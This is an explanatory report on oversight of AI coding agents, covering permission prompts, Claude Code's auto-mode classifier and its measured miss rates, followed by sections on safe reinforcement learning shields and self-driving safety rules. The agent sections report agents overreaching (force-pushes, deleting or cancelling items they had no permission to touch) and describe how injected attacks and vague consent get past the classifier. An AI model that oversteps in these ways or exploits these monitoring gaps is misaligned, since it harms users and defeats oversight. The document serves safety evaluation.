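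Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A plan arrives once and describes the whole job, so a reader has more to disagree with. People also reject plans that are safe but poor, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones. Most permission requests are harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

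### Planting a dangerous command

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people miss a dangerous request. The 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

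The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that it had allowed. Both allowed the remaining 110, so adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of commands blocked by less than one percentage point.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation, because testers were already missing about 83% near the start. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or not understood the commands.

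The testers may also not have cared very much, since they weren't working on their own projects and a mistake wouldn't have hurt them. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and published the study while making that product the default. These problems can't easily explain so large a gap, but 13.6% is probably a poor estimate of how often a programmer would stop a command that threatened their own work.

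People did much better in a study with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones.

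The two studies aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's testers faced one clearly dangerous command among many technical requests, while Yan's participants judged mild overreach that some may have welcomed. Still, the result suggests that the number and wording of prompts matter, and that people aren't always bad at judging an agent's actions.

Yan also let one group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. For private data, "never" would have stopped every excessive action without blocking anything the task needed, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't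 have known that beforehand, so "ask" was a reasonable choice, but it didn't protect them much.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode takes most of these decisions away from the user. In Anthropic's current documentation, each action goes through these steps, with a few exceptions, until one of them settles it:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules for allowing, asking about or refusing actions. It ignores "allow" rules so broad that they would let almost any code run.
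2. It allows tools that can only read or search.
3. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, apart from some protected files.
4. It sends everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, to the classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow or block the action.

Anthropic described the classifier's two stages in March 2026. In the first, a model instructed to block when in doubt gives a quick yes-or-no answer. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons through the decision before answering. Most actions pass the first stage and so skip the slower reasoning.

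The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content that the tools return. If it received the explanations, an agent that had convinced itself to delete a branch could argue persuasively that the user had implicitly agreed. Leaving out tool content, such as web pages and files, keeps planted instructions away from the classifier. The agent still reads that material, so a separate program scans it and adds a warning if it looks like an attack.

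Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results, but this made the classifier worse at catching overreach, perhaps because it had more text to read and more of the agent's own framing in it. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier may lack the facts it needs. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. It also can't read the query result that shows whose job it is. Anthropic has since filled some gaps. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code now checks whether any exist and passes the result to the classifier.

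### How the classifier misreads consent

In March, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. Anthropic then ran it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because an employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it later.

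The second stage accounts for some of the misses. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. At that rate, an agent making 200 ordinary calls would trigger about 17 false alarms. With both stages, it would usually trigger one or none.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) but hadn't mentioned a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

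A court deciding whether an assistant had implied authority answers much the same question, but it can hear from the user and look at how the parties worked together before. The classifier has to decide within moments from an incomplete record.

Auto mode's current rules about consent are stricter than the law's. According to Anthropic's documentation, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, because the user has to describe the exact action. Even "you can force-push" isn't enough unless it names the branch, and an approval normally covers only one action. These rules make it clearer what counts as consent, but the classifier still has to apply them. The March version also had instructions against reading vague requests as permission, and the classifier still made these mistakes.

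### Attacks and real use

Later tests covered deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Across the shared attacks and a second set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had done more than fix the particular examples it was shown.

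A test of prompt injection had a more striking result, but we can learn less from it about auto mode. Trajectory Labs, another outside evaluator, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models using auto mode, and no attack succeeded. But with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop.

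The same test gives better evidence for OpenAI's Auto-review, which uses a separate agent to decide whether Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may act outside its sandbox. Attacks on one OpenAI model succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. In OpenAI's own tests, Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far. They found that attackers could sometimes mislead it, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

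Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

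This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode. If people switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier were equally good at preventing it. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to serious harm overall.

Willison accepts that automated review is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any version could catch every malicious package an agent might install. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

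### An independent stress test

Auto mode did much worse in one independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that asked Claude Code to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests ranged from exact commands to vague remarks such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, a fixed list specified which items the agent could change and which it had to leave alone. The forbidden items closely resembled the permitted ones.

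The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected items it had no permission to touch. Auto mode let through 115 of these 142, a miss rate of 81%. Some of the 115 never went to the classifier, because auto mode exempts certain actions from review. Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

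The published miss rates differ so much mainly because each test counted different things:

| Test | Actions that should have been stopped | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach that someone had noticed | 17% |
| Anthropic, August, classifier | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, August, people | the same 1,053 commands | 86% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | artificial cases of overreach | 10% |
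| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 actions on items outside the user's permission | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | 91 of those 142 | 70% |

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests near the limit of what the user had allowed. The August comparison differs even more. A reviewer can recognise a clearly dangerous command without knowing what the user wanted, but cancelling a job looks the same whether it belongs to the user or to a colleague.

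Vague wording doesn't seem to explain most of the misses. The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit requests, 87.8% for the vaguest, and lowest for those in between. The test was too small to support firm conclusions about these differences, but the classifier often seems to have lacked information about the items themselves. When the stakes were higher, its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of authorised actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

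The test was limited to one Claude model in artificial environments and to the product as it was in April 2026. Another language model judged most of the actions, although a person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44. The 81% is therefore not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, but it does show that a low miss rate on obvious dangers is weak evidence of a low miss rate on less clear ones.

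Models can do far better when someone writes the permission down. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave reviewing models the same action with different evidence of authorisation, such as an active delegation or a withdrawn one. Two of the eight systems judged all 160 cases correctly. Others did badly, including a content-safety model that allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, presumably because a refund or a file transfer looks harmless on its own.

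So the better models can apply a clear permission, and the harder problem is that users seldom give one. More reviewers won't necessarily help. In a larger set of 1,215 requests governed by formal access policies, the best model wrongly approved one. Requiring a second model to agree removed that mistake but blocked 171 legitimate requests.

### Dividing the decisions

Fixed rules suit limits that someone can state exactly and that no later message should override, such as the $500 ceiling on toner. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks an action takes effect before the classifier runs and applies in every mode. Typing "don't push" into the conversation is less reliable because the classifier looks for that instruction each time it reviews an action, and the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation.

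A classifier suits decisions that come up often, depend on context and do limited damage when wrong. Most of a coding agent's shell commands probably involve decisions like this. The August study is a strong argument against giving these decisions to a person who has already answered 50 prompts. But a classifier that misses even one dangerous action in ten shouldn't be the only protection for anything irreplaceable.

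People are most useful for rare decisions with serious consequences and for decisions that depend on facts only they know. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers rely on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some Anthropic customers that divide the work in a similar way. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, use fixed rules to refuse the most dangerous deletions. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The article is marketing for auto mode, which makes its reports of these exceptions more credible, but it doesn't measure whether they prevented any harm.

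A person can make these judgments only if the requests stay rare. In OpenAI's illustration of its own use of Auto-review, 10,000 actions led to 720 reviews, seven refusals and three questions for the user, few enough that someone could read them properly. Progent similarly limits the number of requests by asking only when a task's permissions expand.

The system also has to prompt the manager about the right things. No classifier could work out from the purchase records that the firm has thrown out the printer that uses toner B, but the manager could say so in seconds if asked. The operator could add a rule that prompts the manager whenever past orders include more than one kind of cartridge, and the prompt could name the printer each one fits. If the prompt showed only the product code and a price of $180, the manager would probably click "approve" quickly.

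## How does safe reinforcement learning restrict an agent to safe actions?

A cart or a small drone moves according to known equations, so a program can calculate in advance which actions leave a safe way to continue, and block the others. Researchers have developed this approach largely for reinforcement learning, where the program that chooses the actions starts with almost no information. By contrast, anyone who approves or blocks a tool call has to guess its effects.

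### Learning by trial and error

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment (such as its own position and speed), chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its learned policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more total reward.

Early in training, the agent acts more or less at random. Crashes do no damage in a simulator, but they may destroy a real drone within its first few attempts. The trained policy may also be unsafe, because it can earn a high average reward and still occasionally cause a disaster.

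### Penalties, probabilities and guarantees

The simplest method is to reduce the reward whenever the agent does damage. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) calls this a soft constraint and notes that most research on safe reinforcement learning relies on such constraints. The method needs no model of the environment, but the agent has to cause some damage before it learns to avoid it. If the penalty overlooks some detail, the agent may also learn to exploit the gap.

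Another soft method caps the average damage over many runs. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a cap still permits rare catastrophes. For example, an agent that crashes once in two hundred trips is well within a cap of one crash per hundred.

Methods with probabilistic guarantees block an action if it is too likely to end badly. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the risk of taking action a in state s as:

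risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′)

Here s′ is each possible next state, P is the probability of reaching it, and r(s′) is the chance of eventual failure from that state if the agent acts as safely as possible. The shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions, allows an action if its risk is at or below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the risk of a whole trip can still exceed 1%, because the agent may take another small risk at the next step.

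Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on an agent that had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training.

A hard guarantee rules out failure in every case that the safety model allows. The safety model is the description of the world that the shield uses to predict an action's possible results. Someone has to write this model and set limits on everything uncertain in it, such as how strong a gust of wind a drone might meet.

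### The safe-action set

Krasowski and colleagues define a safety function φ, which takes a state and an action:

φ(s, a) = 1 if the software has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise

The safe-action set for a state contains every action that passes:

A(s) = {a : φ(s, a) = 1}

If the safety model is right, the function never allows a dangerous action, but it may refuse a harmless one because the software can't prove that it is harmless. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode allows some dangerous actions and refuses some harmless ones.

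An action passes verification only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one verified action of its own. If the agent starts in a safe state with a verified action and takes only verified actions, the next state will also be safe and have a verified action. By induction, the agent can never reach an unsafe state or one with no verified action. This holds however badly it has learned its task, because the argument doesn't depend on which verified actions it chooses.

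This definition of a safe action is circular, since whether an action is safe now depends on whether there will be a safe action later. One solution is to calculate in advance a set of states in which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. The shield then only has to check that a proposed action leads to a state in that set. Another solution is to simulate a fixed number of steps and check that the simulation ends in a state where the system can safely stay, such as a standstill.

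The agent must also start in a state with a verified action, and its sensors must be accurate to within known limits. If the real system does something the safety model excludes, the guarantee no longer applies.

### A cart near a wall

Suppose a cart is moving along a track towards a wall at the 10-metre mark. Once a second, the agent chooses an acceleration of +1, 0, −1 or −2 m/s². The last is full braking, which can stop the cart but not reverse it.

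A cart at speed v needs v²/4 metres to stop under full braking. If an action would leave the cart at position x′ and speed v′ after one second, the safety function is therefore:

φ(s, a) = 1 if x′ + v′²/4 ≤ 10, and 0 otherwise

At position 5 m and speed 4 m/s, the four choices work out like this:

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Position after 1 s | Speed after 1 s | Where full braking would then stop the cart | Verified? |
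|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 9.5 m | 5 m/s | 15.75 m | no |
| 0 | 9 m | 4 m/s | 13 m | no |
| −1 | 8.5 m | 3 m/s | 10.75 m | no |
| −2 | 8 m | 2 m/s | 9 m | yes |

The cart doesn't hit the wall within the second under any of the four choices. A check that covered only that second would allow them all, but only full braking leaves the cart enough room to avoid the wall afterward.

Full braking would stop the cart at x + v²/4, and braking fully for a second doesn't change that stopping point. So if the point is at or before the wall now, full braking will still be a verified action a second later, which is the inductive step.

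Uncertainty makes the shield stricter. If the brakes might deliver only 1.5 m/s² on a wet track, the shield has to use that figure in all conditions. The stopping distance becomes v²/3, so a cart at 5 m moving at 4 m/s might not stop until 10.33 m. The shield would then have to make the cart brake earlier, even on a dry track.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Suppose the cart is at position 0 m, still moving at 4 m/s, and the agent proposes +1. The cart would reach 4.5 m at 5 m/s, and full braking would then stop it at 10.75 m, so the shield blocks the action. It allows the other three.

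With replacement, the shield substitutes a verified action that need not resemble the agent's proposal of +1. The substitute can be a fixed fallback, here full braking (−2), or a verified action picked at random. With projection, the shield substitutes the verified action closest to the proposal, which is 0. With masking, the shield removes +1 beforehand, so the agent can choose only from 0, −1 and −2.

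The choice of method affects how often the agent tries each action, and so what it learns. Suppose its learned policy would choose +1 in 60% of cases, 0 in 20%, and each kind of braking in 10%. The shielded cart would then do the following:

| Acceleration (m/s²) | No shield | Fallback replacement | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
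| 0 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| −1 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| −2 | 10% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 25% |

Projection changes the proposal least, but it tends to leave the agent with few verified actions in later steps. If the agent keeps proposing +1, projection first substitutes 0, which takes the cart to 4 m at an unchanged 4 m/s, where only −1 and −2 are verified. It then substitutes −1, which takes the cart to 7.5 m at 3 m/s, where only full braking is verified. The fallback would have put the cart at 3 m and 2 m/s after the first second, where all four actions are verified.

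### Building a shield by solving a game

One formula is enough for the cart, but other systems have rules about sequences of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre a second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, to limit wear.

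The method turns these rules into a game between the system and the environment. The system opens or closes the valve, and the environment determines how the water level responds. That response can be anything the safety model allows, including the worst case for the system. The system wins if it never breaks a rule.

Software can solve such a game by elimination. It starts with every state in which no rule has been broken. It then removes any state where the environment can make a move after which no action by the system leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the system can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in that region.

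For the tank, the game has 602 states. The finished shield enforces two limits that nobody wrote into the rules. It doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres the valve could admit another 6 before it is allowed to close. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, because a closed valve has to stay closed while up to 3 litres drain away.

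Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, under the safety model, that action could lead to a violation. They built the tank's shield in under a second and one for a simulated car in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed into a wall, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, a shield prevented all violations of two rules about when a submarine may surface, and the agent's performance stayed the same.

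### Control barrier functions

Elimination works on a finite list of states, but positions and speeds vary continuously. For such systems, engineers often use a control barrier function, written h(s), which is zero or positive in safe states and negative outside them. Suppose the state changes at the rate m(s) + b(s)a, where a is the action. The shield then requires:

∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s))

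The left side is how fast h is changing. On the right, α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The rule therefore lets h fall quickly while the system is far from danger, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once h reaches zero.

For the cart, h can be the distance left after full braking, 10 − x − v²/4. If α(h) is h, the rule becomes a ≤ 2(h/v − 1). At 5 m and 4 m/s, h is 1 and the cart has to brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder. At 0 m, still at 4 m/s, h is 6 and the rule permits +1 m/s², which the earlier check refused. The two results are consistent because the earlier check committed the cart to +1 for a full second. A barrier function assumes continuous control, so the cart can start braking a moment later.

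Barrier functions work well with projection because, for systems of this form, finding the permitted action closest to the proposed one is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Finding a suitable h is harder, especially when obstacles move.

### The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two standard control tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and holding a simulated drone steady in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. They trained five variants of common learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO) ten times each and gave all the shields the same set of safe states.

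None of the shielded agents broke a safety rule, during or after training. On the drone task, three of the unshielded agents had violation rates between 94% and 96% even after training, although one version of PPO had no violations. The shields worked as designed, but the disturbances stayed within the limits they were designed for, so the results provide little evidence of how well shields would work in less predictable conditions.

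Replacement earned the most reward on average, even though it substituted a random verified action in the main comparison. Krasowski and colleagues suggest several reasons. Random replacements lead the agent to explore the whole safe-action set, whereas projection keeps sending it to the edge, where it soon has few options left. With projection, small rounding errors also left the software unable to find any permitted action. Masking works well when there are a few separate actions, but for continuous actions their version had to approximate the safe-action set with a box, which excluded many safe actions. With SAC on the drone task, projection changed 52% of the trained agent's actions, while random replacement changed 5%.

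The ranking is an average over a few algorithms and doesn't hold for all of them. On the drone task, masking earned slightly more reward than replacement when the algorithm was TD3, and projection earned more than random replacement when it was the continuous version of PPO. Two small balancing tasks are also weak evidence about larger problems. The benchmark better supports the general claim that agents can learn well behind a shield. On average, shielded agents that also received a penalty for each refused proposal earned more reward than unshielded agents.

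That penalty is one way to handle what the agent learns from an action it didn't choose. If it proposes +1 and the shield brakes instead, the agent could credit the resulting reward to +1, to braking or to both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends learning from the action that the system carried out. In the benchmark, this helped with projection but made replacement worse, especially with PPO, which is designed for training data from its own current policy. Penalties don't always help. In one of the mazes that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, only an agent trained without penalties found the best route.

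If training credits the reward to the action the shield refused, and adds no penalty, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because proposing them has no bad consequences for it. Even with a penalty, it may keep proposing them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### Does safety cost performance?

Krasowski and colleagues describe a frequent trade-off between safety and performance. For example, a faster car arrives sooner but has more trouble avoiding collisions. Oh and colleagues later studied a perfect shield, or filter, which changes an action only if it would take the system out of the largest possible set of safe states. They proved that an agent that learns the best policy behind such a filter, and keeps using the filter afterwards, does as well in the long run as the best policy that is always safe.

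The cart's formula is a perfect filter in this sense, as long as the brakes behave exactly as described. A shield that required an extra metre of room would not be a perfect filter, and the theorem would no longer apply. For complicated systems, engineers usually have to approximate the largest safe set. Even so, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training on a standard set of simulated tasks, and their agents performed as well as or better than unfiltered ones by the end of training.

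Projection has its own learning problem, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If the cart could choose any acceleration at 0 m and 4 m/s, projection would change proposals of +0.8 and +1 to about +0.74. Both would earn the same reward, so the agent couldn't tell which was closer to being safe. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores that information. With such a penalty, projection might do better than plain projection did in the earlier benchmark.

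### Choosing better among safe actions

A fallback action can be safe but useless. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid, then put new obstacles in its path. The agent ran into them when it had no shield. A shield that replaced each unsafe move with "stop" prevented every crash, but the agent then stood in front of the obstacles indefinitely.

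Their own shield uses a model of the grid to simulate the results of each safe move, including the shield's later interventions, and picks a move that leads towards the goal. Looking one step further ahead was enough to find a way round, with routes averaging 6% longer than the shortest possible. Looking two steps further cut this to 5%, but raised computing time per move from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds. In another test, where a gate was closed at first and opened at the third step, the plain "stop" shield did slightly better because the agent happened to be waiting at the gate. The method doesn't guarantee good routes when obstacles move.

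Alshiekh and colleagues had already proposed a simpler improvement, in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield runs the first safe one. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent takes whichever permitted action it has learned to value most when the shield refuses its first choice. The shield also updates its safety model with data from the agent's experience, but to improve the model, the agent has to try actions that the current shield would refuse.

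*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) also describes a method that does not need a complete model. The system learns to estimate the probability that a whole course of action, lasting several steps, will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than checking single steps, with no loss of task performance. But a learned estimate can be wrong, so the method cannot strictly guarantee safety.

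### Easier tools

For years, few people outside the field used shields, partly because the software was awkward. Pranger and Könighofer describe their earlier program, Tempest, as the only one they know of that builds shields for environments with random events. Users had to run it from the command line and write their own code to connect its output to a learning agent. In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, which builds shields inside Python, the language most reinforcement learning researchers use. A user supplies a safety model, a rule and a risk threshold, and can then add the shield to an existing training program in a few lines of code.

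The safety model is still the difficult part. TempestPy generates the model automatically for the grid worlds it comes with, but for anything else the user has to write one in a specialised language. The software also lists every state individually, so it can handle only small problems.

The rule can also be difficult to write. In the recent work that Krasowski and colleagues surveyed, most rules required a machine to stay stable or to reach a goal without entering a forbidden area. Traffic rules, such as waiting at a red light and then moving off promptly but safely, are more complicated.

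## How are a self-driving car's actions kept within safe bounds?

The cart in the earlier example could always avoid the wall if it braked in time, because the wall didn't move. A self-driving car also has to avoid other cars, which move as their drivers choose. Any software that keeps it within safe bounds has to rely on an assumption about what those drivers will do, and the software's guarantee holds only if that assumption is correct.

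### Why no action is absolutely safe

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. No action in ordinary traffic meets this definition, so a car can be absolutely safe only if it stays parked. For example, a car in the middle lane of a highway may have other cars in front, behind and on both sides, and if they close in, it has nowhere to go.

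The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, and they didn't want to rely on test mileage alone. They estimated that human driving causes about one death per million hours, and they wanted a car a thousand times safer. Showing that a car met this standard would take roughly 30 billion miles of road testing, and they would have to start again if the driving software changed.

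Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), has the more modest aim that the car should never cause an accident and should be careful enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It starts from five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where you can't see well, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

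Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains how a computer can check safety rules for driving. For each driving situation, such as following a car or crossing a junction, engineers write a condition and a response. The car can test the condition instantly from current positions and speeds. If the condition holds when the car starts the response, a proof guarantees that the car won't collide, as long as other road users behave as assumed.

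If everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents. Hasuo thinks this is unrealistic with human drivers on the road, but expects RSS to help decide who is liable after a crash, namely whoever broke the rules. A court would not have to agree. The rules also may not fully capture careful driving. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into a formal logic of obligations and found that it allows a car to facilitate an accident.

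### The safe following distance

The simplest RSS condition concerns two cars in one lane. The rear car needs a gap large enough to stop in, even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The calculation uses these quantities:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's reaction time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate before it reacts.
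- b is the braking that the rear car can guarantee.
- B is the hardest braking expected of the front car, and is greater than b.

In the worst case, the rear car speeds up throughout its reaction time. It covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes to a stop over a further (v_r + aρ)²/(2b). Meanwhile the front car stops after v_f²/(2B). The smallest safe gap is the difference:

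d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the gap between the two cars is smallest either at the start or at the end. Once the cars are at the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react, might accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car might brake at 8 m/s².

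| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car travels before it reacts | 10.4 m |
| Rear car brakes from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m |
| Front car brakes from 20 m/s | −25.0 m |
| Smallest safe gap | 43.2 m |

The required gap is sensitive to the assumptions. If the rear car were guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s², 24 m would be enough. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 5 m less than expected, and a rear car that kept exactly the required gap could hit it. Still, a formula that accounts for speed is clearly better than the fixed five-metre rule in AgentSpec's driving tests.

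### When the gap is too small

Under RSS, the situation is dangerous as soon as the gap falls below d. During its reaction time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than a. It must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must not set off.

If the front car brakes and a safe gap shrinks below 43 m, the rear car starts responding while it still has room to stop, so it can't hit the front car. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies the next time it becomes dangerous. This is the inductive reasoning behind shields, but the safety model here also includes assumptions about another driver.

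The argument doesn't cover cases where another driver cuts in and leaves too small a gap. If a car cuts in 30 m ahead at 20 m/s and then holds a steady speed, the rear car has to brake for a little over half a second, down to about 17.7 m/s, before the gap is safe. If the other car brakes at 8 m/s² right after cutting in, the rear car can't avoid a collision by braking at 4 m/s². Under RSS, the driver who cut in would be at fault for doing so recklessly.

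When several cars are nearby, the software works out the required response to each one separately and follows the strictest. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up because another is approaching from behind. If it did, the car could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Checking a plan against every lawful movement

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, take a different approach, called online verification because the software checks each plan while the car is driving. It goes through these steps:

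1. An ordinary planner proposes a path, using its best guess of what others will do.
2. A prediction program calculates every place that each other road user could lawfully reach over the next few seconds.
3. The software finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the car could still get out of trouble.
4. It plans a fallback manoeuvre from that moment, by braking or swerving. The manoeuvre has to avoid all the places from step 2 and end somewhere the car can stay safe, such as a standstill in a suitable spot.
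5. If it finds such a manoeuvre, the car may follow the proposed path up to that moment. If not, the car carries on with its previous verified plan, including the fallback.

The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and afterwards always has a verified plan to fall back on. *The accident preventers* (2020), an article from the Technical University of Munich, where researchers developed the method, explains how the software can predict the movements of other road users fast enough. The software uses simplified models of cars and pedestrians that can move more freely than real ones, so the predicted positions include every position a real road user could reach, plus some that none could.

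*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) applied the method to a left turn recorded in Munich. At first the software couldn't rule out a collision with an oncoming car, because the test car might have had to wait in the junction for a cyclist. The fallback therefore stopped the car before the junction. Once the cyclist had passed, the software verified that the turn was safe and let the car cross ahead of the oncoming traffic.

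The method doesn't depend on how the planner works. *SanDRA* (2025) uses similar predictions to check a language model's driving decisions. It also uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to discard options that would break traffic rules, but it checks safety against the full range of possible movements.

### Tests on a track and in traffic

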